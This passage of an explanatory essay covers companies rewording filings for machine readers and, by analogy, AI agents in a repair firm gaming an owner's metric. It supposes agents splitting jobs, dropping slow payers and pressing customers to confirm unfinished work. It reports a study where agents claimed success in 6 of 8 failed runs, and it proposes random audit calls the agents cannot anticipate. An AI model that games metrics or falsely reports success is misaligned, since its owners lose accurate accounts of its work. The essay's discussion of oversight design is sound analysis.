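Companies also adapt to machines that read their filings. Automated downloads of American annual and quarterly reports grew from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and avoided language that algorithms score as negative. Companies' responses to two new tools for measuring tone, research on financial wording in 2011 and the language model BERT in 2018, supported the explanation that machine readers had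 caused these changes. A program that judges companies by their tone may therefore record an improvement when only the wording has changed.

An AI-run firm could adapt faster, since its agents can read the rule and change their behavior the same day. If the owner punishes a high unconfirmed share, the agents might turn down slow-paying hospitals, split one repair into five small jobs that customers confirm at once, or pester customers to confirm work that isn't finished. Each of these would lower the share but might leave the owner worse off.

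Keeping the whole test secret isn't a good answer either, because agents often fail by misunderstanding what the owner wants. Orzechowski and colleagues compared agents given the usual instructions with agents also told the exact target, the deadline and the condition for success. Failures fell from 23 of 56 runs to 8, but the better-informed agents still reported success in 6 of those 8 failures.

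An owner could therefore tell the agents exactly what counts as a finished repair without revealing which customers will get a phone call. If one reported job in six is false, as in the repair example, calling 20 randomly chosen customers in a month has about a 97% chance of finding at least one false job, provided every call reaches someone who can answer. The agents can't prepare for the calls as long as the owner draws the sample from all the jobs they report and finds the telephone numbers independently.
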